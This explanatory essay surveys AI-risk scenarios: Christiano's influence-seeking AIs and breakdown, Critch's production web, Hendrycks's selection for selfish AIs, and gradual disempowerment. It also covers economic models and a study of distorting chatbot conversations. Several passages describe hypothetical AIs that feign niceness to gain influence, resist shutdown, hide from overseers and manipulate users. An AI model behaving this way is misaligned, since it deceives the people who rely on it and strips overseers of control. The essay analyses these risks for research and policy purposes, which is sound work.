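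A simple statistical model shows how a proxy comes apart from its purpose. Suppose that a strategy's score is its real benefit plus whatever it gains by deception, and that these two parts vary independently, each following a bell curve. Of the amount by which a chosen strategy beats the average score, the share that is real will on average be

σ_b² ÷ (σ_b² + σ_d²),

where σ_b is the spread (standard deviation) of real benefits and σ_d is the spread of gains from deception. If the spreads are equal, half of the improvement is real. If AI discovers so many new ways to deceive that σ_d becomes three times σ_b, only a tenth of it is. People still gain something in this model, and Christiano also expects them to get richer for a while. They would be worse off only once the deception did damage of its own, for example by hiding a problem until it was too late to fix.

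For a while, people could notice bad proxies and improve them. But as the world became more complicated, they would need AI to do this, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. Many people would sense that something was wrong without knowing what to change. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Even experts could reasonably disagree about whether things were going badly, since the manipulation might look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

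In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not simply take back the work they had delegated to AIs. He imagined 100 billion AI workers doing that work. Humans would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them from trying. If the AIs are counted as people, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose humans taking the work back.

### The breakdown

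Christiano's other worry is that some AIs would seek influence for its own sake or as a means to something else. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wanted influence would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce such an AI. Many goals would give an AI a reason to seek influence, as instrumental convergence implies, and far fewer would match what its makers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking AIs would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

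Once influence-seeking AIs existed, people would struggle to get rid of them. If people gave more responsibility to the AIs that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best way to gain influence. An overseer could catch an influence-seeking AI only by understanding something the AI did not, so humans would eventually need AI overseers, some of which might want influence too.

At first the influence-seekers would be useful and harmless, because that would be their best way to gain influence. A few might misbehave openly. For example, an automated company might disappear with its money, or an automated police system might seize resources to avoid being shut down. People would fix these small failures, perhaps so well that no medium-sized failure ever alarmed them enough to rely less on AI.

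Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking AIs would then gain more by positioning themselves for the aftermath of a collapse than by continuing to cooperate. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might start the collapse. A few AI systems would fail in these unfamiliar conditions and disrupt others, and frightened people would make matters worse. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they would be left with powerful AIs that were still seeking influence and that they probably could not remove. Christiano also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Any attempt to respond might fail because nobody would carry that out either.

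The slow decline is marginalisation. People stay alive, and officials and shareholders keep their positions, but humans lose influence because their reasoning can't compete with strategies that AIs have refined by trial and error. No AI has to seek power for this to happen. The breakdown is a takeover, because AIs gain control that people did not mean to give them and cannot take back. Christiano does not specify how many people would survive it.

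The decline makes the breakdown possible by making people dependent on AI, but it need not lead to one. If AIs pursued only profits or approval ratings rather than influence, the decline could continue indefinitely. Christiano expects millions of AIs with simple goals eventually to oppose any large attempt at reform, so the decline could also turn into something close to subjugation without a breakdown, even if no AI were trying to rule.

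### The production web

In Christiano's slow decline, people still matter as customers and voters, if only as people to manipulate. In the "production web" that Critch (2021) describes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the economy eventually has no use for them even as customers. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies AI risks by who is accountable for them. They use it as their example of a disaster for which nobody in particular is responsible.

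The story begins with software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. Firms that let it do so work faster, so their competitors copy them, and the software takes over more senior roles, sometimes including the chief executive's. One company adapts it to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software.

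Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than a person. People who lose their jobs receive generous severance, and average living standards rise in almost every country. Some firms keep human workers on principle but can't match their competitors' prices and go out of business.

Automated firms also come to prefer trading with one another, because firms run by people take longer to make decisions. Mines, builders, utilities and freight companies trade with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. A mine might sell metal to a factory that makes equipment for a power company, which supplies the mine with electricity. Once the firms produce everything they need between them, they form a closed loop that can run without human workers or buyers.

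People have little reason to object at first, because the firms sell them many cheap goods. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the machines are serving people or "merely appeasing" them. In Critch's first version of the story, the firms stop using banks and pay each other in digital currencies, so auditors have no records to follow. Competition law doesn't help either, because it judges companies by their effect on consumers, who are doing well. The firms have learned their goals by imitating human business leaders, and these goals are some mixture of profit, size, market share and status that doesn't include keeping people alive.

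Critch and Russell's real example of a harm with no culprit is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes, but people were able to step in and reverse the damage. To suggest how a system might become hard to reverse, Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built but now find very difficult to shut down or regulate, and to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and then have to protect the trees to survive.

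### Why it might not matter who does what

Critch compares the production web to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and that friend catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on which person or machine carries out each step.

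Critch retells the story with the steps changed, but humans die out in every version. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. A third version takes only about two years, because it ends with factories that can each build five more factories a day.

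Every version involves competition, which works as a control loop. Slower producers, whoever they are, lose business to faster ones, and people are slow producers. If Critch is right, fixing or closing one company would achieve little because another would take its place. He thinks people need both to make AIs that care about human survival and to reduce the competitive pressure. He also points out that some agent-agnostic processes are good, and hopes competition to supply better regulation could be one of them.

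Critch's retellings illustrate his claim but are not evidence for it, since he chose how each one ends. It is also unclear why competition should make people lose more than their jobs. A fully automated firm could work just as fast while paying its profits to human shareholders and obeying their instructions, and those shareholders would want clean water and air.

One answer is that the firms' goals differ from their owners', as in Critch's story. Another is that each firm might serve its owners faithfully but harm the owners of other firms. Suppose a thousand firms can each make $1 million by polluting, and each firm's pollution does $10 million of damage, spread evenly among the owners of all the firms. A firm's owners bear only $10,000 of the damage from its pollution, so they gain by polluting. But if every firm pollutes, each group of owners makes $1 million and loses $10 million. Governments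 usually deal with this problem by taxing or banning the pollution, so this second answer works only if the firms have outpaced or captured their regulators.

### Extinction without an attack

The firms in the production web gradually use up or ruin things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, though nobody sets out to kill people. In an ordinary economy, an industry that killed its customers would lose its income and shrink. But the firms in the production web buy from one another, so the damage could continue after most people were dead.

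Of these resources, farmland and fresh water would probably run out first, while oxygen would last much longer. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the oxygen would last about 30,000 years, so even an industry a thousand times larger would need decades to use it up.

By the time people agree that the firms are a threat, they depend on those firms for food and other basic needs. They have to decide together when and how to shut the firms down, knowing that this will cause great hardship. Critch and Russell expect, at best, decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, and possibly famine. At worst, people go to war with the automated companies or die before they can organise a response. Critch also describes a slow war between human powers, in which each side reluctantly keeps building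 deadlier robots until everyone on both sides is dead.

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective. The production web is a possible counterexample, because none of its firms has that objective. But Critch doesn't estimate how large the industry would have to become before it left no refuge, or how long a few thousand people with their own food and power could survive. His story therefore makes a better case that people could lose control than that everyone would die.

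### Critch's estimate

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch nevertheless gives a 50 per cent chance that people keep control of the first AGI systems but gradually cede the Earth to AGI, and die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of these. He places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. He gives a further 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of survival.

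When a reader asked whether the two routes overlapped, Critch replied that he had counted them separately. So he thinks humanity has a 65 per cent chance of getting past the first danger and, if it does, about a 77 per cent chance (50 ÷ 65) of dying out by the gradual route.

These numbers are Critch's personal judgement. He offers no model for them, and they depend on his expectation that AGI would probably arrive before the end of 2029. He also has a commercial interest in part of the argument, since he recommends strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, especially healthcare, and he runs a healthcare AI company. He discloses this and says he chose the business because of the risk.

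The 2024 post gives another reason why obedient AIs might not save people. Critch expects between 1 and 10 per cent of humans to accept an economy that leads to human extinction, and to grow more powerful by helping it along until they die too. He calls their attitude successionism. Some might welcome AIs as humanity's successors, while others might just care more about their own short-term goals. He bases his estimate partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and thinks more than 1 per cent of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel this way. This is a personal impression rather than a survey result, and people who talk calmly about extinction might act differently if it were close.

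A commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. They would mainly need to agree that extinction was coming and what to do about it, and AI could help them reach both agreements during the years a gradual process would take. This objection is good if people still have their power when they agree, but in Critch's story they agree too late.

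### Whether natural selection would favour selfish AIs

Competition might also change what the AIs themselves are like. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will evolve, and that evolution will tend to make the most influential ones selfish. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and he takes his starting point from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who set out three conditions for natural selection:

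- Variation means that individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention means that later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness means that some variants spread more than others.

None of these conditions mentions genes or living things. The same is true of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait changes over time. If copies resemble their originals exactly, the equation is

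change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄*,

where *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and the trait then becomes more common.

AI development meets all three conditions fairly easily. Companies and armies adapt AIs to different jobs, which produces variation. Developers reuse code, data and designs, so new AIs resemble old ones even when developers train them from scratch. Users adopt some AIs much more widely than others. But web browsers also meet the conditions, as Hendrycks explains, and people don't generally worry about browsers becoming selfish. He therefore also has to show that selfish AIs would leave more copies.

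His main reason is that scruples limit what an AI can do. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that a law-abiding AI has, and more. An AI that has made itself hard to switch off will also outlast one that people can easily remove. And an AI can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful. Hendrycks doubts that the forces behind cooperation in nature would protect people. Animals help others that can return the favour, but humans would have little to offer AIs far more capable than they are. Animals also help their relatives, but AIs would be more closely related to one another than to people.

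Small advantages can add up quickly. Suppose that one AI in a thousand will break rules when it can get away with it, and that these AIs leave 10 per cent more copies in each generation than the others. They would outnumber the others after 73 generations, because 1.1⁷³ is just over 1,000. At one generation a month, that would take about six years. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually be far shorter, with perhaps millions in a human lifetime.

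Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. An accounting program could be selfish in this sense and still let its owner delete it at any time. Such mild selfishness is enough to marginalise people, but a takeover would need AIs that resist them.

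The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that developers choose which AIs to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), they accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to the domestication of animals. Wild animals survive by looking after themselves, whereas domestic animals can be bred for docility and obedience. The more intelligent planners direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. So even a ruthless market might not favour selfish AIs, since customers would presumably not want to buy an AI that worked against them.

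In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry considers evolution a better-founded worry than instrumental convergence. He calls evolution a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things.

In the example above, developers could reverse the trend by deleting just 10 per cent of the rule-breaking AIs in each generation, since 1.1 × 0.9 is less than 1. But that assumes the rule-breakers are all equally easy to find. If some are harder to find, deleting the ones that get caught leaves the better hiders to multiply. Hendrycks describes a similar problem with a dog in Paris in 1908, which was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. People later realised that the dog had started pushing children into the river and then rescuing them.

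Hendrycks's evidence from the history of AI is mixed. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which are more capable but much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, which makes bad behaviour harder to spot, but not that they will tolerate disobedience once they spot it.

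Boudry and Friederich's comparison also depends on people remaining the breeders. If AIs took over the design and selection of new AIs, as they do in *AI 2027*, they might not select for obedience to humans. Competition could push companies to hand that job to AIs, just as it pushes firms in the production web to hand over management, because a company that waited for human approval would fall behind.

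## Gradual disempowerment: the argument of Kulveit and colleagues

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argue that people could lose control of the future even if every AI did what its users asked and none sought power. By contrast, the firms in the production web pursue goals that leave people out, and Hendrycks's argument depends on AIs being at least mildly selfish. Kulveit and colleagues presented a version of the paper in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

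Kulveit and colleagues' central idea is that economies, cultures and governments meet people's needs partly because they can't run without people. AI could remove that dependence one job at a time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, describes the predicted result as a "systemic drift" that nobody can reverse in practice.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than most writers on AI. In their sense, an economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, whether or not the result is just. Their argument has six steps:

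1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems relied less on people, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results could drift away from what people want.
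4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all became badly misaligned, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and might be unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

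The implicit kind of influence is easy to miss because every society so far has had it. A city has clean water partly because residents can complain to the water company or vote out the council, but also because employers need healthy workers and the government needs healthy taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all the work and fighting, residents would have only their complaints and votes to rely on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But even those societies relied on people, which limited what their rulers could do and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

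The third claim describes the loss of a restraint, which does not by itself cause harm, and the fourth describes the incentives that push toward harm. A company that can profit by making its product addictive, for example, already has a reason to do so, and AI would help the company do it better.

### The economy

Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas all want to earn a living. The customers can pay mainly because they work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and workers' share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century. People therefore do most of the work and decide most of what firms produce.

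Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. AI could increasingly do both. Firms would have strong reasons to use it this way, because AI is easy to copy and largely free of the minimum wages and social security contributions that employers must pay for people. Even the expectation of automation can speed it up. If students stop training as translators because they expect software to do the job, employers soon have little choice but to use the software.

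As people earned less, they would buy less, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would lose their force once employers could replace the strikers with AIs, and boycotts would matter less as human customers became a smaller part of the market. AIs would also make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and would make them too quickly and on too large a scale for people to check.

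### Relative and absolute disempowerment

A worked example shows how people could go from relative disempowerment, where they lose influence but still live well, to absolute disempowerment, where they can't meet their basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich.

Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, but total wages stay at 60 units. If prices and the number of workers also stay the same, workers are no poorer on average. But their share of output has fallen from 60 to 6 per cent, and the other 940 units go to whoever owns or controls the machines.

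Land could easily become ten times more expensive, because nobody can make more of it. If landowners keep taking the same fraction of total income, rents will rise as fast as the economy grows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages as a share of it | 60% | 6% |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 |
| Price of a plot of land | 1 | 10 |
| Plots that total wages could buy | 60 | 6 |

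The same pay now buys a tenth as much land. A household that used to spend a tenth of its income on land, including the land that grows its food, would need its whole income to keep using the same amount.

Relative disempowerment leaves people in want only if machines compete with them for something they need and cannot replace. Taller buildings and indoor farms, for example, might save a household by letting it live on less land. Kulveit and colleagues name land, energy and raw materials as things machines might compete for. They add that markets might stop maintaining infrastructure and supply chains that people depend on, because human customers would bring in too little money. Some goods could stay very cheap, so a person might have endless virtual entertainment and still be unable to afford food.

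Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because people would lose influence everywhere and permanently, and they need a good deal of land and energy to live. They say little about how the last people would die. Someone who owned a farm outright could keep eating from it, whatever the price of land, until they lost it to taxes or force. Their argument is more convincing about relative disempowerment. They regard that as an enormous loss of potential too, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose.

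### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs, stories and beliefs as competing to spread, much as living things do. Some, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, spread because they are useful. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now all of them have needed human hosts, which has limited the damage, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

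AI could remove this limit by writing, spreading and choosing cultural material itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A short prompt can now make models from other companies behave like Sydney. The harm has been small, but Sydney spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

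People have good reasons to let AI into their culture. A chatbot can offer more patience and affection than most people get from their friends, and it can tailor a song or a story to one listener. AI could also test new material much faster than people. Societies took decades to learn to deal with spam and addictive video games, and they might not have that long to recognise a persuasive new ideology.

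Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America. In some ways these peoples' cultures are more vibrant than ever, since modern tools help artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but the peoples themselves have little influence over the states around them. Under absolute cultural disempowerment, people would no longer understand most of the culture around them, or would become a resource for ideological battles between networks of AIs. This would require AIs to be an audience for culture as well as its authors. If AIs wrote an ideology but only people believed it, the ideology would still need living believers, which would partly preserve the existing limit on the harm it could do.

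### States

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped make governments more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers had to educate them, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations.

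Rentier states, which get more of their income from rents such as oil revenue than from taxes, show what can happen when a government needs its people less. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Profits from AI could have the same effect. If a government raised most of its money from a few data centres instead of from taxes on wages, it could impoverish its workers without losing much income.

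AI could also replace the people who enforce a government's orders, and automated weapons might carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse, as troops in Moscow did in 1991. Surveillance could help a government stop protests before they began, and laws that AIs drafted might become too complicated for citizens to challenge. Governments would find it hard to resist using AI in these ways, because a country that relied on human soldiers and officials could fall behind its rivals.

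Norway is an exception to the comparison with oil. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large income from rents. But Norway still needs Norwegians to serve as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, so its example does not show what would happen if a state needed people for almost nothing.

### How damage spreads, and why it might last

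Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems' influence on one another can cause harm as easily as prevent it. Governments can regulate firms and public opinion can restrain governments, but for decades tobacco companies also used their money to shape both public policy and public attitudes to smoking. Firms that grew rich by automating could similarly spend some of their profits on securing laws that favour more automation and winning customers for it, which would make them richer still.

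Protecting human influence in one part of society can also weaken it in another. For example, citizens might ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, but the power to do this would also give the state more control over what they believe. Giving voters more power over the state instead would let harmful cultural changes affect government more directly.

Anyone who predicts permanent marginalisation must explain why people could not take their decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that reform needs money, votes or public opinion, and that the process that marginalises people would weaken all of these at once. People might also lack the skills to make those decisions. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) expects people to lose the ability to think critically and make decisions even if AI always acts in their interests, because anyone who insisted on deciding for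 themselves would get worse results. He compares humanity to a person under conservatorship, whose guardian makes decisions for them.

These are good reasons to expect recovery to become harder over time, but they do not show that it would become impossible. Nobody has identified the point at which it would, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as a question for further research.

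### Whether people would still have work

The economic part of the argument assumes that AI would push wages towards a very small share of income. A common objection is that technology has always created new jobs. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, answer this objection by dividing work into tasks much smaller than jobs. Writing prompts for an AI is a new job, but it consists of old tasks such as deciding what to ask for, writing a request and judging the answer. If machines can do all of these small tasks, they can also do any new job that combines them.

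In Korinek and Suh's model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing power each requires. Tasks complement one another, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest, as a restaurant with robot cooks will still be short of waiters. This raises wages at first. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, and measure capital (*K*) and labour (*L*) so that a unit of each gets the same amount done. Workers stay scarcer than machines as long as

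*a* < *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*).

Above that level, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can absorb. Some workers have to compete directly with machines, and pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

In an illustrative economy with one unit of labour, nine of capital, and tasks that are fairly hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5), the wage peaks at about 4.3 times its level without automation. At that point, machines can do 68 per cent of tasks and workers receive about two-thirds of all income. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, the economy is about 50 per cent larger than at the wage peak, but the wage has fallen back to its level without automation and workers receive a tenth of all income.

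Building more machines delays the fall in wages. With 99 units of capital instead of nine, workers stay scarce until machines can do 99 per cent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If enough tasks always remain for humans, wages can rise for ever. But if machines can eventually do everything, no finite amount of capital keeps workers scarce, and wages collapse.

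Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. According to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages in the 20-year scenario grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year scenario, the collapse starts in the third year. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves many harder ones, and wages fall, then recover as capital accumulates. Korinek and Suh also show that a society could protect wages by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or by slowing automation, which would reduce output somewhat.

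Comparative advantage is another reason to expect people to keep their jobs. Even if AIs were better at everything, their time would be limited, so it might make sense to leave people the work where AI's advantage is smallest. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that people could still earn wages after AGI, and thinks average wages would be higher than before. But a worker's pay can't exceed the cost of replacing them with a machine. If $50 of computing time can do an hour of a lawyer's work, nobody will pay a lawyer more than $50 for that hour.

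Restrepo also argues that AIs would eventually do every type of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. By this he means work that the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as energy production or logistics. If AIs did half of this work and people did the other half, only the AI half would grow with the supply of computers, and economic growth would stall. People might keep some optional work, perhaps in the arts or hospitality. Fortune (2026) reported his view that most jobs would not be automated because they are not important enough to be worth replacing.

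In this model, labour's share of income can be no larger than

*H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the computing power that it would take to replace all human workers. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Counting eight billion people as workers, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and eight-million-fold before *Q* equalled *H* and labour's share could be at most half. It grew about a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007 and has grown by about as much again since. At the more recent pace, the two would become equal in roughly three or four decades, or sooner if an AI could do a person's job with less computing than a brain uses.

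Comparative advantage is therefore a fair answer to the fear that nobody would have a job, but it does not address relative disempowerment. Workers the economy can do without have little power, because a strike by them does it little harm. Positive wages also do not rule out hunger. Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources such as minerals could hold back growth and worsen the outlook for wages, and a worker who competes with machines for energy or land could earn a wage and still be unable to live on it.

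### Whether owning capital would protect people

If income moves from workers to machines, people might keep it by owning the machines and living as shareholders. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, calls this possible but unlikely in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He compares it with the position of European landowners before the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital, controlled politics and could have paid for the new factories and railways. Within 100 to 200 years they had only minor influence in most industrial countries, even those that had no political revolution.

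Millidge thinks that human shareholders would face the same problems. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories, and it could change again to something that today's owners do not hold. Investors cannot solve this by diversifying, because much of the growth comes from new firms whose shares outsiders can't easily buy. Owners also know less than the people who run their companies. A landlord could charge a farmer almost everything the land yielded because both knew roughly how much that would be, but he could not do this to an industrialist because he didn't know what a factory would earn. AI managers would have a much larger advantage in knowledge, so some of the gains would go to them.

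Even a small loss of share matters if it repeats. If existing owners start with the whole economy and lose 1 per cent of their share in each round of investment, they hold about half of it after 69 rounds (0.99⁶⁹). Millidge thinks that incumbents in today's economy capture less than half of new value. Owners who kept only half of their share in each round would hold about 0.1 per cent of the economy after ten rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so these losses would come sooner.

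The calculation assumes that AIs can keep what leaks to them. Commenters on Millidge's post objected that an AI that belonged to a person and worked loyally for them would hand its gains back. One compared loyal AIs to an industrial revolution in which many of the industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching the aristocrats. Others pointed out that many heirs of the European nobility are still very rich, though this overlooks the noble families that war and revolution ruined. Millidge expects people to live much better than today, perhaps for many decades, while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. To prevent this, he would ban AIs that can copy themselves and pursue long-term goals without human direction.

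Ownership of the machines would also be unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's blog, explains why fortunes tend to become more concentrated. Rich people save more of their income, and large funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. Most people now have wages as well as whatever they own, but if wages were only a few per cent of total income, someone without capital would have almost nothing. Owning capital may therefore protect the influence of some people but not most.

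### Whether governments could share the wealth

Governments could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. In the earlier example, a tax of 10 per cent on the 940 units that do not go to workers would more than double what workers receive. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people comfortable, but argue that the danger would then come from the state. Citizens would lose their economic hold over the government, because it would no longer depend on their taxes, and they would rely on it for their living. The government could, for instance, threaten to stop paying anyone who joined a protest.

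Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They can't strike and many pay little tax, but governments court them because they vote. So votes give power to people who don't work, at least where officials and soldiers respect elections. Those officials and soldiers have a personal reason to do so, because they have parents and pensions of their own. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this support. If citizens owned shares outright, the government would have less power over them than if it sent them a monthly payment, but Millidge's doubts about ownership would then apply.

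Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in important industries. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AIs may own and develop AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to work mostly as stopgaps, because complying with them means giving up some profit or power, which creates a reason to evade them. A country that adopted such limits alone might also fall behind countries that did not. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

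### Evidence from real conversations

The labour-share figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite show no long-run decline, but this is limited reassurance because a rapid fall can follow a long stable period. In the example based on Korinek and Suh's model, labour's share fell from two-thirds to a tenth as automation rose from 68 to 90 per cent of tasks.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about AI and human judgement in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote it. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

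The study concerns "situational disempowerment", in which a person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. Suppose someone who values a local forest is too busy to write to the planners about a scheme to clear it, and asks an AI to write the letter. If the letter does not express their real opinion, the AI has disempowered them in this sense, even though they understand the facts and know what they care about. Losing a skill does not count by itself. For example, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered if he can use GPS to go where he wants just as well.

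One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated each type of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues could rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They found a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

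About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them word for word. Some later regretted it and said the messages did not sound like them. Signs of actual distortion were rare, appearing in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a likely minimum, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

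Using Claude to judge Claude is risky, so Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones. More than 95 per cent were within one level of the human rating. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval from users than average. This bears on the fourth claim of Kulveit and colleagues, that existing incentives already reward some things that are bad for people. Developers often train chatbots on human approval, and a company that did so without other safeguards could make its product both more popular and worse for its users. In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases also became more common, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues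 do not know why, though different kinds of users may have begun to send feedback.

None of this measures humanity's share of influence. People can follow bad advice and still own companies, or have accurate beliefs but no economic role. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between following bad advice and losing influence. Before AIs replace people outright, people who work with AI will probably outcompete those who work without it. If the work of these human–AI teams does not reflect the values of the humans in them, important decisions could begin to drift from those values while people still appear to be making them.

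### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track gradual disempowerment before it has gone far. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. Ordinary statistics would count an AI's earnings as income from capital, and so would not distinguish an economy that people own and direct from one that they only own. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how much money AIs spend without supervision.

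For culture, they suggest measuring what share of widely consumed material people create, how common and deep relationships with AI become, and how well AIs can persuade people or invent ideologies. For politics, they would measure how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and what role AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces. They would also test whether elections and other democratic procedures still change what governments do. Finally, they would track how influence passes from one system to another, for example when AIs take part in lobbying.

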